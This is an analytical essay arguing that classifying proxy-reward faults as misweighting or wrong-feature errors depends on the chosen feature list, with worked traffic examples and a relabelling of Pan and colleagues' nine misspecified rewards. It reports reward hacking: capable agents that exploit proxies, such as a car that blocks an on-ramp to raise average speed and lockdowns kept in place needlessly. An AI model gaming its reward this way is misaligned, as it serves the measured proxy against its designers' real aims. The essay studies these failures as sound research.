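# Misweighted Rewards and Wrong-Feature Rewards: Does the Difference Depend on How Features Are Listed?

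## Proxy rewards, features, and the three kinds of reward error

A reward function assigns a number to an artificial agent's behaviour, with higher numbers for better behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to behave in ways that earn more reward. Designers can rarely write down the true reward, which scores behaviour exactly as they would want, so they train the agent on a substitute called the proxy reward. The agent may then score well on the proxy reward but badly on the true reward.

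A proxy reward may include the right features but weight them wrongly, as when a traffic controller's reward penalizes both delay and fuel use but penalizes fuel use too lightly. Or it may include the wrong features, as when the reward counts average speed although the city cares about travel time. Researchers classify examples by these errors, but the classification depends on how the proxy and the true reward are written down, and the same pair of functions can be classified either way. It is therefore unclear whether the distinction describes the errors themselves or only how the rewards are written, and whether it is useful to designers in either case.

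### Rewards, policies and optimizers

A policy gives the probability of each action an agent could take in each state of its environment. Following a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. In the terms used by Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, the reward function assigns a number to each step of the trajectory, and the return is the sum of those numbers. Because chance usually affects which trajectory a policy produces, designers judge the policy by its expected return, the average over all the trajectories it might produce.

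An optimizer is any procedure that searches for a policy with a high expected return. Many optimizers repeatedly estimate how well the current policy does and change it to one that should do better. The reward is the optimizer's only information about the designer's intentions, so if the reward is wrong, even a perfect optimizer can find a policy the designer doesn't want.

The search uses the reward only to rank policies. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change that ranking. Neither does adding the same number to the reward at every step, at least in the never-ending tasks that Van Roy (2025) considers in *Reward Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture notes. The differences between policies' scores therefore matter, while the absolute size of a reward means little.

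### Why designers use proxies

In chess, the true reward is easy to write for a player who only wants to win. Van Roy gives every won position 1, every lost position −1 and every other position 0. The true reward for driving is much harder to write. Knox and colleagues list progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car, and they note that the stakeholders vary with the place and the manufacturer. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remark in a footnote that a driver is perhaps really maximizing "personal happiness", which is very hard to compute from the positions of cars.

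So designers measure a proxy, something related to what they want. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives the example of a recommender system whose engineers may want to improve users' well-being, but find it hard to measure and use clicks or watch-time instead. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), developers of today's large language models build the proxy from human annotations, labels from other AI models, or programs that check answers.

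A proxy that is close to the true reward can still do damage. Van Roy's notes give an example with three states: a common state worth 0, a stepping stone worth −1, and a goal worth some large number M. The agent can reach the goal only through the stepping stone, and after each visit to the goal it must spend a very long time in the common state. Suppose the proxy matches the true reward everywhere except at the stepping stone, where it gives M/20, perhaps because the designer noticed that good outcomes tend to follow that state. If M is large enough and the wait long enough, an agent that maximizes this proxy stays at the stepping stone. Its true reward is then −1 at every step, the worst average any policy could get.

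*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* counts a proxy as misspecified whenever it does not rank outputs in the same order as the true objective. Knox and colleagues applied much the same test to published rewards for self-driving cars. They compared a trip that ends in a crash halfway to the destination with a car that stays parked. Of the nine reward functions for which they could estimate both scores, seven scored the crash higher. The test requires only the scores and a human judgement about which outcome is worse, so a failure does not show whether the collision penalty was too small or the reward measured the wrong things altogether. To address that question, one has to look at how the reward is put together.

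### Rewards as weighted sums of features

Designers often write a reward as a weighted sum:

R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

Each f is a feature, a measurable quantity such as commute time. Each w is a weight, the amount that one unit of the feature adds to or subtracts from the reward. In Abbeel and Ng's highway driving example, the features include whether the car has just hit another car and whether it is in the middle lane, and the weights represent how a driver trades these off.

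The form is still common. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes it as typical of current driving rewards. When Knox and colleagues asked research teams how they had designed their rewards, all eight that answered had started from a weighted sum, then adjusted the weights or revised the features by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Developers of language models use the same form when they train on rubrics, which are lists of criteria such as correctness, clarity and safety. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines the reward for a response as the weighted sum of its scores on the criteria.

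In an invented example, a city scores traffic plans by two features, the average commute in minutes and the average number of hard accelerations per trip, which stand in for carbon emissions. Lower values are better for both, so both weights are negative. The true reward has weights of −1 and −3, while the proxy has weights of −1 and −1.

| | Commute (minutes) | Hard accelerations | True reward | Proxy reward |
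|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 30 | 5 | −45 | −35 |
| Plan B | 26 | 7 | −47 | −33 |

Plan A comes out ahead by 2 points under the true reward, and plan B does under the proxy. An optimizer using the proxy to choose between these two plans would pick the wrong one. The order flips when the weight on accelerations passes −2, where both plans score −40. A proxy with a weight of −2.5 would therefore have the wrong weight but still rank these two plans correctly, though it might misrank another pair.

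The table gives only averages for each plan, which are enough to calculate its score. Abbeel and Ng use the fact that the expected value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected values to show that a policy's score is the weighted sum of its expected feature totals. Two policies with the same expected totals therefore get the same score, whatever the weights are.

A weighted sum of features can express what people care about because the features themselves can be as complicated as one likes. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) makes this point about its own use of the form, and adds that once the features are fixed, the weights specify the reward completely. Li and colleagues mention a driving system, CaRL, which mainly rewards completing the route and handles infractions by ending the drive or by multiplying the reward by a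 number less than 1. Such a product is not a weighted sum of its factors, but a designer can treat the whole product as one feature with a weight of 1. The boundary between features and weights is therefore partly up to whoever writes the reward.

A feature list is the set of features used to write the rewards. In the traffic example, it contains commute time and hard accelerations. The span of the list is the set of all rewards that a designer can produce by choosing weights for its features. The true reward and the proxy in the table are both in the span of this list. A reward that also penalizes injuries to pedestrians is outside the span, unless injuries can be calculated as a fixed weighted sum of commute time and hard accelerations.

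Abbeel and Ng's test environment is a simpler example of the same thing. They divided a 128-by-128 grid into 64 square blocks and gave each block a feature equal to 1 when the agent is inside it and 0 otherwise. A reward is in the span of these features exactly when it is constant within each block. They also consider a true reward slightly outside the span. They write it as a weighted sum of the features plus a leftover term, and show that the performance their method loses is at most proportional to the largest value of the leftover.

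A feature list is a basis when no feature on it is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose the city adds a third feature, equal to the commute time plus the number of hard accelerations. The span stays the same, but weights are no longer unique. The true reward can now have weights −1, −3 and 0, or 0, −2 and −1. All three weights differ, but the reward is the same, and plan A gets −45 either way. With a basis, each reward in the span has exactly one set of weights, so it makes sense to ask whether two rewards have the same weights. Features can overlap in meaning and still form a basis. Knox and colleagues give the example of a penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair costs. Both cover damage to the car, but the collision penalty also covers harm to people and the repair penalty also covers ordinary wear, so neither can replace the other.

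### Misweighting, ontological and scope errors

Pan and colleagues sort faulty proxies into three kinds and illustrate each with a traffic example. They needed these categories for nine misspecified rewards they built for experiments in simulated environments.

Misweighting occurs when the proxy and the true reward capture "the same desiderata" but differ on how important each is. In the paper's example, the true reward combines commute time and acceleration, and a proxy that underweights acceleration penalizes carbon emissions too little. The table above shows a case of misweighting.

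An ontological error, or wrong-feature error, occurs when the proxy and the true reward use different desiderata to capture the same concept. For example, a city that wants to reduce congestion could measure it by average commute time or average vehicle speed. The error is ontological if the true reward uses one and the proxy uses the other.

A scope error occurs when the proxy measures the desired outcomes over too small a region or too short a time. For example, monitoring speeds on every road may cost too much, so a city monitors only the highways, and congestion moves to the local streets.

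Knox and colleagues say any designer of a driving reward has two jobs. The first is to identify the attributes that matter and put numbers on them, and the second is to combine those numbers into one. The first two kinds of error correspond to these jobs, and it seems a designer could get either one wrong separately. The eight teams in their survey also seem to have treated the jobs as separate, adjusting the weights or revising the attributes.

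All three definitions mention desiderata, which are things that someone wants. To decide whether two rewards involve the same desiderata, someone must already have a list of them. The list is easy to overlook in the traffic illustrations because commute time and speed are so familiar as separate things. But a reward function only assigns numbers to what happens, and a reader can't tell from the scores −45 and −47 alone that they came from commute time and hard accelerations. The definition of an ontological error itself involves two levels of description, since commute time and speed count as different desiderata for one concept, congestion. A person who listed concepts instead of measurements would list congestion for both rewards.

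How an omission is classified depends on how the features are listed. Suppose the true reward penalizes hard accelerations and the proxy ignores them. One engineer could say that the proxy lacks a feature, and another that it has the feature with a weight of 0. Knox and colleagues treat a missing attribute as a separate fault, to be fixed by adding the attribute. But they also describe a reward that omits an attribute as indifferent to it, and a reward that gives the attribute a weight of 0 is equally indifferent.

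Researchers who supply the list of features usually say that they are assuming it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a paper on robots that learn rewards from human teaching, notes that engineers may craft the features by hand, learn them from data or extract them from a language model, and then takes a candidate set as given. That is reasonable for the paper's purposes, since the robot needs some features to start with, but the list is extra information that the two rewards do not contain.

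### Another meaning of "ontological"

The word "ontological" has a second use in writing about artificial agents, which is easy to confuse with the first. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) uses "ontology" for an agent's model of the world, and asks what happens to the agent's goal when a better model replaces the old one. In one example, an agent's goal is to hold a region of space at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent moves from classical to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, and it is no longer obvious what would satisfy the goal. In a simpler example, an agent's goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor with four positions, and it discovers that the corridor has five. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* extends the term to people, with the example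 of a believer who loses faith in God and no longer sees the point of many former goals.

In the error that Pan and colleagues describe, everyone's model of the world stays the same. The city understands commute time and speed throughout, and its proxy is well defined. The only problem is that the proxy is a different function from the true reward. De Blanc's agent, by contrast, may have started with exactly the right goal, but once its model of the world changes, it cannot apply that goal until somebody translates it.

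### Three questions about the label

Suppose an engineer calls a proxy reward's fault a misweighting. If that label depends only on the proxy and the true reward, anyone who knew the score each one gives to every possible course of events could work out the label without knowing how anyone had written the rewards down.

The label might instead depend on a feature list as well as the two rewards. Two engineers with different lists could then label the same proxy differently, and each could be right relative to her own list. "This is a misweighting" would be incomplete without a feature list, just as "the station is on the left" is incomplete without the direction the speaker is facing.

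The answers to the other two questions don't settle whether the label is useful, meaning whether it helps someone find and repair the fault or predict what a strong optimizer will do with the proxy. An engineer who works from the same feature list every day could find a label helpful even if it depends on that list. She could also be left not knowing what to change by a label that depends only on the rewards.

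## How rewriting the features turns one error into the other

Whether a proxy reward counts as misweighted or as using the wrong features depends on how the features are listed, as a small calculation shows. In a simpler version of the traffic example, a city scores plans by T, the average delay in minutes, and A, the average number of hard accelerations per trip. The true reward is R = −(T + A), and the proxy is P = −(T + 0.5A). When the features are listed as T and A, both rewards use both features and give delay the same weight, but the proxy gives accelerations half the right weight. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* defines misweighting with an example of this form.

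Now suppose a second engineer prefers the features S = T + A and D = T − A. Adding the two definitions gives T = (S + D)/2, and subtracting them gives A = (S − D)/2. She substitutes these into the rewards:

R = −(T + A) = −S

P = −(T + 0.5A) = −[(S + D)/2 + (S − D)/4] = −(0.75S + 0.25D)

The true reward now uses only S, while the proxy also uses D. The second engineer would report that the proxy includes an irrelevant quantity, which is a wrong-feature error.

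A third engineer uses the features B = T + A and C = T + 0.5A. With these features, R = −B and P = −C, so the rewards have no feature in common. To him, the city wanted one thing and measured another, as it would if it wanted short commutes and measured speed. A fourth engineer keeps A but pairs it with C. Since T + A = C + 0.5A, she writes R = −(C + 0.5A) and P = −C, and concludes that the proxy leaves out accelerations.

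| Feature list | True reward | Proxy reward | Apparent fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, A | −T − A | −T − 0.5A | One wrong weight |
| S = T + A, D = T − A | −S | −0.75S − 0.25D | The proxy has an extra feature |
| C = T + 0.5A, A | −C − 0.5A | −C | The proxy lacks a feature |
| B = T + A, C = T + 0.5A | −B | −C | No feature in common |

All four engineers describe the same two functions. Suppose plan 1 has a 30-minute delay and 4 hard accelerations, and plan 2 has a 27-minute delay and 8 hard accelerations. The plans score −34 and −35 under the true reward, and −32 and −31 under the proxy. The second engineer gets the same proxy scores from her own features. For plan 1, S is 34 and D is 26, so the proxy score is −(0.75 × 34 + 0.25 × 26) = −32. An optimizer maximizing the proxy picks plan 2, the worse plan, whichever list the engineers use.

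S is meaningful even though it adds minutes to a count of accelerations. The true reward subtracts one point per minute and one per acceleration, so S is the number of points a plan loses. It is harder to see why anyone would want to measure D. That may be a reason to prefer T and A, but it doesn't follow from the two reward functions.

### The general statement

More generally, if neither of two rewards R and P is a constant multiple of the other, we can choose one feature list in which they share no features and another in which they share every feature.

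The first list uses R and P themselves as the features. They form a basis because neither is a multiple of the other. On this list, R has weights (1, 0) and P has weights (0, 1), so the two rewards share no features.

For the second list, define

b₁ = (2P − R)/3 and b₂ = (2R − P)/3.

Then

b₁ + 2b₂ = (2P − R + 4R − 2P)/3 = R

2b₁ + b₂ = (4P − 2R + 2R − P)/3 = P

So R has weights (1, 2) and P has weights (2, 1). Both rewards use both features and differ only in the weights. Each feature list can be calculated from the other, so the two lists have the same span, and switching between them is a recoding. In the traffic example, b₁ is −T/3 and b₂ is −(T + 1.5A)/3.

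If the original list has more than two features, an engineer can start with R and P, or with b₁ and b₂, then go through the list and add each feature that is not a weighted sum of those she already has. This gives her a basis for the whole original span. The added features have a weight of 0 in both rewards, so they don't affect the comparison.

The same method can give R and P any two sets of weights that are not multiples of each other, not just (1, 2) and (2, 1), so even the apparent size of a weighting error depends on how the features are listed. With the features f₁ = −T − 501A and f₂ = 500A, the true traffic reward is f₁ + f₂ and the proxy is f₁ + 1.001f₂. The proxy now seems to have one weight wrong by 0.1%, but it still picks the wrong plan.

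Proportional rewards are the exception. If P = cR for some number c, then each of P's weights is c times the corresponding weight of R on every basis. When c is positive, the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, so there is no error to label. When c is negative, P reverses the ranking, and on every basis it uses the same features as R with the signs of the weights reversed. This is the only harmful error that counts as a misweighting on every basis. When c is 0, P is 0 everywhere and ranks all policies equally.

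A proxy that isn't proportional to the true reward can still be harmless. In a never-ending task, R and R + 5 rank policies the same way, but they aren't proportional unless R is constant, so this harmless difference can look like either kind of error, depending on how the features are listed.

### Published definitions that start from a list

Theoretical work on proxies often draws a distinction similar to that between misweighting and wrong features. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, separates three kinds of proxy. A subset proxy responds to only some of the features that matter. A second kind uses the right features with a simpler formula, such as x + y where the true utility is αx + βy. A third uses different features altogether, chosen because they correlate with the ones that matter. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study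 what they call tradeoff proxies, which increase with every attribute that people value but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. In their example, the true value is 2a + b and the proxy is a + 2b. These are the weights from the proof above, so if we took 2a + b and a + 2b as the attributes, the true value and the proxy would have none in common.

It works in the other direction too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a designer who can mention only some of the attributes that matter. They illustrate this with a recommender system whose true utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue M, quality of engagement Q, diversity of content V, and community well-being W. The designers put only M and Q into the proxy. If the proxy is simply M + Q, the formulas for b₁ and b₂ give

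b₁ = (M + Q − V − W)/3 and b₂ = (M + Q + 2V + 2W)/3.

The true utility is then b₁ + 2b₂ and the proxy is 2b₁ + b₂, so a standard example of omission has become a misweighting. Adding M and V to the list, each with a weight of 0 in both rewards, restores the span of the original four attributes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell would not accept b₁ as an attribute. They assume that raising any attribute while holding the others fixed raises utility, and that every attribute uses up some limited resource. Raising the diversity of content lowers b₁, so b₁ is not a separate good in their sense. Cross and colleagues make the same assumption about utility. That assumption is reasonable when the attributes are things like happiness or good engagement, but it restricts which attributes can be listed before anyone compares the true utility with the proxy.

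The choice of feature list can also change what an algorithm does. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, consider an agent that receives two conflicting rewards and has to stay uncertain between them. In one of their models of error, each feature's weight may be corrupted independently. The agent should then treat as possible every reward that takes each of its weights from one input or the other.

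If such an agent receives the two traffic rewards written in terms of T and A, the rewards agree on the weight of T, so the only candidates are R and P. If they are written in terms of S and D, they differ on both weights, so there are four candidates. One of these is −(S + 0.25D), which equals −(1.25T + 0.75A), a reward the agent would never have considered using T and A. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' rule is sensible if errors affect one weight at a time, for instance because a different person set each weight. But in that case, how the error arose determines which feature list to use, and this can't be worked out from the rewards alone.

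### Changing units, recoding and changing the span

People who say that they have "rewritten the features" may have done any of three things, with different effects on the label.

Changing a feature's units multiplies it by a constant. If the city measures delay in hours (H = T/60), the rewards become R = −(60H + A) and P = −(60H + 0.5A), so the weight on delay is 60 times larger in both. The proxy still has the right weight on delay and half the right weight on accelerations, so the label stays the same. But the ratio between the weights of two features changes. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe a traveller, Alice, who might value flights at −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. If her assistant counts minutes instead, the −9 becomes −0.15. Her preferences are the same, but time now looks less important than money.

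Recoding mixes features while keeping their span, as in the step from T and A to S and D. Any recoding that does more than change units and reorder the list changes the label for at least one pair of rewards. Such a recoding must turn some reward that used a single feature into one that uses two or more. Varying the weights on those new features separately gives other rewards that use the same features but are not multiples of the first. On the old list, these other rewards must have used a different set of features from the first, because two rewards that use only the same single feature are multiples of each other. Pairing the first reward with any of them therefore gives a wrong-feature error on the old list and a misweighting on the new one.

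Enlarging or shrinking the span changes which rewards a designer can write. Suppose the city also cares about injuries, I, and its true reward is −(T + A + 10I). This reward is outside the span of the city's two features, T and A. Using S and D instead doesn't help, because any weighted sum of S and D is also a weighted sum of T and A. Adding I to the list enlarges the span, and the true reward then has weights −1, −1 and −10, while the proxy has −1, −0.5 and 0. A further recoding can then make both rewards use the same features. Leaving out injuries can therefore become part of a misweighting, but only after someone adds a measurement of them.

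A change that looks like new units or a recoding can still change the span. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies by 1.8 and adds 32, so a penalty per degree Celsius is not a multiple of the Fahrenheit reading. The penalty stays in the span only if the list also includes a constant feature. Replacing commute time with average speed usually changes the span too, because average speed is not a multiple of commute time.

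A less obvious case comes from an experiment in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues, 2026). One agent, the leader, sets the insulation and airflow for eight zones of a simulated building, while another, the follower, runs the heating and cooling. The leader has to infer the follower's reward from its behaviour. In one test, that reward includes products of the temperature deviations in two zones, such as s₁s₂, but the leader's model allows only squares, such as s₁² and s₂². No weighting of these squares can produce s₁s₂. If the model instead used the squares of u = s₁ + s₂ and v = s₁ − s₂, its span would include the product, because u² − v² = 4s₁s₂. Replacing s₁ and s₂ with u and v loses no information about the temperatures, but the squares of u and v span a different set of rewards.

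Kusaka and colleagues tested three kinds of faulty feature model separately, and the three map well onto the distinctions here:

- With a true reward outside the span, the leader's return was between −128.4 and −129.5, about the same as the −129.6 it earned with the correct features.
- With three weights fixed at 1 when the true values were 8, 3 and 8, it was −129.9.
- With two or five unnecessary features, whose true weight was 0, it was −131.8 or −130.9.

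A leader that ignored how the follower would react earned −153.2, so none of the three faults did much damage, but I wouldn't conclude that such faults are usually harmless.

 The method deliberately suppresses the parts of the reward that the data reveal least about, and the three fixed weights were among those parts.

### The span test

The useful question is whether the true reward lies in the span of the listed features, meaning whether some weights on them would reproduce it, because recoding the features doesn't change the answer. If some weights on the old features reproduce the reward, an engineer can write the old features in terms of the new ones and read off the new weights, and she can do the same in reverse. So two engineers whose lists have the same span always agree on the answer, even when they label the error differently.

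*Misspecified Linear Bandits* (2017) contains a precise version of the test. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of options to collect as much reward as possible. The paper models the options' average rewards as a weighted sum of features plus a deviation. If the deviation lies in the features' span, meaning it is itself a weighted sum of them, different weights can account for it and the rewards are still exactly linear in the features. Otherwise, even the best weights leave some error.

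Researchers can also measure the gap. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) splits a reward into the part that weights on the features can express and a leftover part, which a small neural network approximates. It then multiplies the leftover by a number α to produce a family of test rewards. At α = 0, weights on the features can express the whole reward. At α = 1 it is the original reward, and larger values move it further from what the features can express.

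Whether the true reward appears to be in the span of the features depends on which situations the engineers include. If they compare only the two traffic plans, and plan 1 causes no injuries while plan 2 causes one, the true scores are −34 and −45, with a penalty of 10 points per injury. Weights of about −0.70 on delay and −3.27 on accelerations reproduce both scores, so the reward seems to be in the span of T and A even though neither feature measures injuries. This happens because there are as many weights to adjust as scores to match, so a meaningful test needs more situations than features.

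When both rewards are in the span, a recoding can produce either label, by the proof above. When the proxy is in the span but the true reward is not, no recoding can turn the error into a misweighting unless someone first adds a feature.

### The longest and shortest lists

The result of the span test depends on which features are listed, so a designer can determine it in advance by making the list long enough or short enough.

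At one extreme, the list has a separate feature for every combination of state and action. Each feature counts how often its combination occurs, and its weight is the reward for that combination. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, use one feature for each combination of state, action and next state, and show that this list can represent any ordinary reward function. Every error is then an error in the weights, provided that 0 counts as a weight. For Abbeel and Ng's 128-by-128 grid, a list with one feature per cell would have 16,384 features instead of 64, and its span would include every reward that depends only on the agent's position. Kusaka and colleagues note that features of this kind make the choice of features harmless in discrete environments. No finite list can do the same in continuous environments, which have infinitely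 many states.

A misweighting on such a list can still be disastrous. In Van Roy's stepping-stone example, a list with one feature per state has only one wrong weight, but that is enough to keep the agent at the stepping stone. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) finds that in this example, under the same conditions, even a small proxy reward for the stepping stone keeps the agent there.

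At the other extreme, the proxy is the only feature on the list. The span then contains only multiples of the proxy, so any true reward that is not proportional to it lies outside the span, and the error is a wrong-feature error. The mathematics allows this list. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that writing a reward as a weighted sum is no restriction, because the reward itself can be one of the features. Lang and Forré describe a list whose only feature is "goodness", meaning the true return. They find it uninteresting for their purpose, inferring the true return from human feedback, because anyone who knew the feature would already know the true return.

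Lang and Forré's simulated robot hand is an example between the extremes. The hand and a button each occupy one square of a two-by-two grid, which makes 16 states, and the hand has five possible actions. Listing every combination of state and action gives 80 features. The true reward is 1 for pressing when the hand is on the button and 0 otherwise. Lang and Forré assume that the human evaluator doesn't care whether the scene is rotated or reflected, so they merge combinations that differ only in that way, which leaves 11 features.

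Now suppose a proxy rewards pressing only when the button is in the top left corner. On the list of 80, the true reward gives a weight of 1 to pressing in each of the four corners, while the proxy gives 1 to one corner and 0 to the other three, so three weights are wrong. On the list of 11, the four corners are a single feature, so no weights can produce the proxy. This time the proxy is outside the span, while the true reward is inside it on both lists.

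Even the longest of these lists leaves some rewards outside its span. A bonus for finishing a trip without any hard braking depends on the whole trip and is not a sum of rewards for separate steps. It is in the span only if the state includes whether the car has braked hard.

### Leaving a feature out or giving it a weight of zero

An engineer can describe the proxy −T as omitting accelerations or as giving them a weight of 0, and the label for the error depends on which description she chooses. In its simulation of COVID policy, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* classifies a proxy that underpenalizes health costs as misweighted and one that ignores political costs as ontological.

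The label changes when the weight reaches 0, but the optimizer's choice need not change there. Of the two traffic plans, plan 1 has 3 more minutes of delay and plan 2 has 4 more hard accelerations. A proxy that penalizes delay at 1 point per minute prefers plan 1 only when it penalizes each acceleration by more than 0.75 points. It picks plan 2 whether the penalty is 0.5, 0.01 or 0. Its choice changes at 0.75, where the error is labeled misweighting on both sides.

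The exception is when two plans have the same delay. Any positive penalty on accelerations, however small, then makes the optimizer pick the plan with fewer of them. With a penalty of exactly 0, the two plans score the same, and the optimizer may pick the one with far more accelerations.

The same device covers proxies that seem to share no features with the true reward. Neth considers a true utility of x and a proxy of y, and puts both features on one list. The true utility then has weights (1, 0) and the proxy has weights (0, 1). Neth can therefore treat a correlated proxy as one that omits x, and apply Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about proxies that omit attributes. In general, merging the features of any two rewards into one list gives each reward a weight of 0 on every feature it lacked.

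So "the proxy is missing a feature" can describe two situations. The feature may be on the list with a weight of 0, in which case the designer already measures it and can include it by changing its weight. Or it may be outside the span of the listed features, as injuries were for the city that recorded only delay and accelerations. In that case, someone has to start measuring it.

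## The nine published examples under different feature lists

Pan and colleagues labelled their nine faulty proxies and measured whether each one did harm. There are few enough examples to relabel them one at a time and see how the comparison between the kinds of error changes.

### What the study tested

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* reports experiments in four simulated environments:

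- In the traffic simulator, the agent controls a few cars among others that drive as humans do. One of the roads has an on-ramp from which cars must merge onto a highway.
- In the COVID simulator, the agent sees test results and decides whether to tighten, relax or keep the current restrictions.
- In Riverraid, an Atari game, the agent flies a plane over a river and earns points for destroying enemies.
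- In the glucose simulator, the agent gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes.

For each environment, Pan and colleagues chose a true reward and at least one faulty proxy. They trained agents on the proxy and scored the agents' behaviour with both rewards. To see what happens as agents become more capable, they varied the size of the neural network that chooses the actions. The largest network had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

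| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Published label | True reward fell? | Phase transition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too lightly | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too lightly | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
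| COVID | Penalizes health costs too lightly | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Penalizes movement too lightly | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

A fall in true reward means that more capable agents earned less of it than less capable ones. They may still have done at least as well as a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later used comparison with a reference policy to define reward hacking.

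In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward fell with what Pan and colleagues call a phase transition, a sudden change in behaviour once the agent is capable enough. The clearest example is the proxy that uses average speed, where a small network drives its car from the on-ramp onto the highway, but a large network stops the car on the ramp and blocks the cars behind it. Highway traffic then no longer has to slow down to let cars in, so average speed rises while the drivers on the ramp wait indefinitely. In the remaining case, the glucose simulator, the true reward fell without a sudden change in behaviour.

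Under the published labels, the true reward decreased in one of the four misweighting examples, three of the four ontological examples, and the single scope example. On a quick reading, wrong features look more dangerous than wrong weights.

Pan and colleagues also varied capability in other ways. When they trained agents for longer on the Riverraid proxy that penalizes movement too lightly, the true reward fell, although the table records no fall for that proxy. So a misweighting that looks harmless in one comparison can do harm in another. In the traffic simulator, giving the agent finer control over its cars' acceleration also lowered the true reward. In the COVID simulator, when they tested more of the population to give the agent better information, its proxy reward stayed about the same and its true reward fell slightly.

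### Features with a weight of 0

Three of the five examples that the study does not call misweightings become misweightings if an omitted feature counts as a feature with a weight of 0.

The simplest is the COVID proxy that ignores political cost. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, used the same environment and published the weights:

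| Feature | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Infections | 10 | 10 |
| Political cost | 10 | absent |
| Lower level of restrictions | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Smooth changes in restrictions | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With 0 in place of "absent", the proxy has the right features and one wrong weight.

As with the two traffic plans, giving the political penalty a tiny weight instead of 0 would probably have changed little. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) reports that an agent trained on this proxy keeps strict lockdowns in place even when few people are infected. A weight of 0.01, a thousandth of the proper weight, would give the agent very little reason to lift them.

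A weight of 0 and a missing feature can still have different effects on a training method that works from a feature list. One of the methods that Liu and colleagues tested trains an agent to do well under the least favourable weights on a given list. They trained the agent using only the proxy's features, so political cost was outside the span of rewards considered during training. Its performance declined when they evaluated it under the least favourable weights on the true reward's features. Performance declined very little with a second method, which doesn't use a feature list.

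The scope error can be relabelled in the same way. Suppose the true reward depends on delays on highways, H, and on local streets, L, so that R = −(H + L). A city that monitors only the highways uses the proxy P = −H. With H and L as the features, the proxy gives local streets a weight of 0. In the simulated version, the proxy gives a weight of 0 to every stretch of road away from the merge. A proxy that covers too short a period gives a weight of 0 to everything that happens later.

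If the features are instead H and the total delay H + L, the two rewards share no feature, so the scope error becomes a wrong-feature error. Unlike the other labels, "scope" does indicate which weights are 0, namely those for places or times outside the monitored range. But a designer needs a list organized by place or time to see that pattern.

The Riverraid proxy with a shooting penalty is the reverse case: it has a feature that the true reward lacks. If the feature list includes shots fired, their true weight is 0 and their proxy weight is negative. This proxy was the only ontological error that did not lower the true reward. Pan and colleagues describe the behaviour it rewards as a "pacifist run". Larger networks shot less often but steered better and survived longer, so they collected more points by passing checkpoints.

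### Average speed and commute time

The proxy that uses average speed is harder to relabel, because speed and commute time seem to be different features. One could list both and give each reward a weight of 0 on the one it lacks. In the version that Liu and colleagues used, the two rewards already share two features, acceleration and the distance between vehicles, with weights of 1 and 0.1 in both, so the combined list would have four features and the proxy would have two wrong weights. This description is correct, but it doesn't explain why an agent that maximizes speed would block a ramp.

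A different feature list does. In an invented example, ten cars each have to travel 1,000 metres. In ordinary traffic they all drive at 20 metres per second and take 50 seconds. If one car stops on the ramp, the other nine can drive at 25 metres per second and take 40 seconds. The simulation ends after 300 seconds, so the stopped car's travel time is counted as 300 seconds.

| | Average speed (m/s) | Average time (seconds) |
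|---|---|---|
| All ten cars at 20 m/s | 20 | 50 |
| One car stopped, nine at 25 m/s | 22.5 | 66 |

The proxy is the average speed, and the true reward is minus the average time. The second situation therefore scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

The features can instead be the number of cars at each speed. Each car at 25 metres per second adds 25/10 = 2.5 to the average speed and 40/10 = 4 to the average time. The same calculation for the other speeds gives the first two columns of weights below.

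| Feature | Proxy | True reward | Proxy, rescaled | True reward, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cars stopped | 0 | −30 | −4 | −25 |
| Number of cars at 20 m/s | 2 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Number of cars at 25 m/s | 2.5 | −4 | 1 | 1 |

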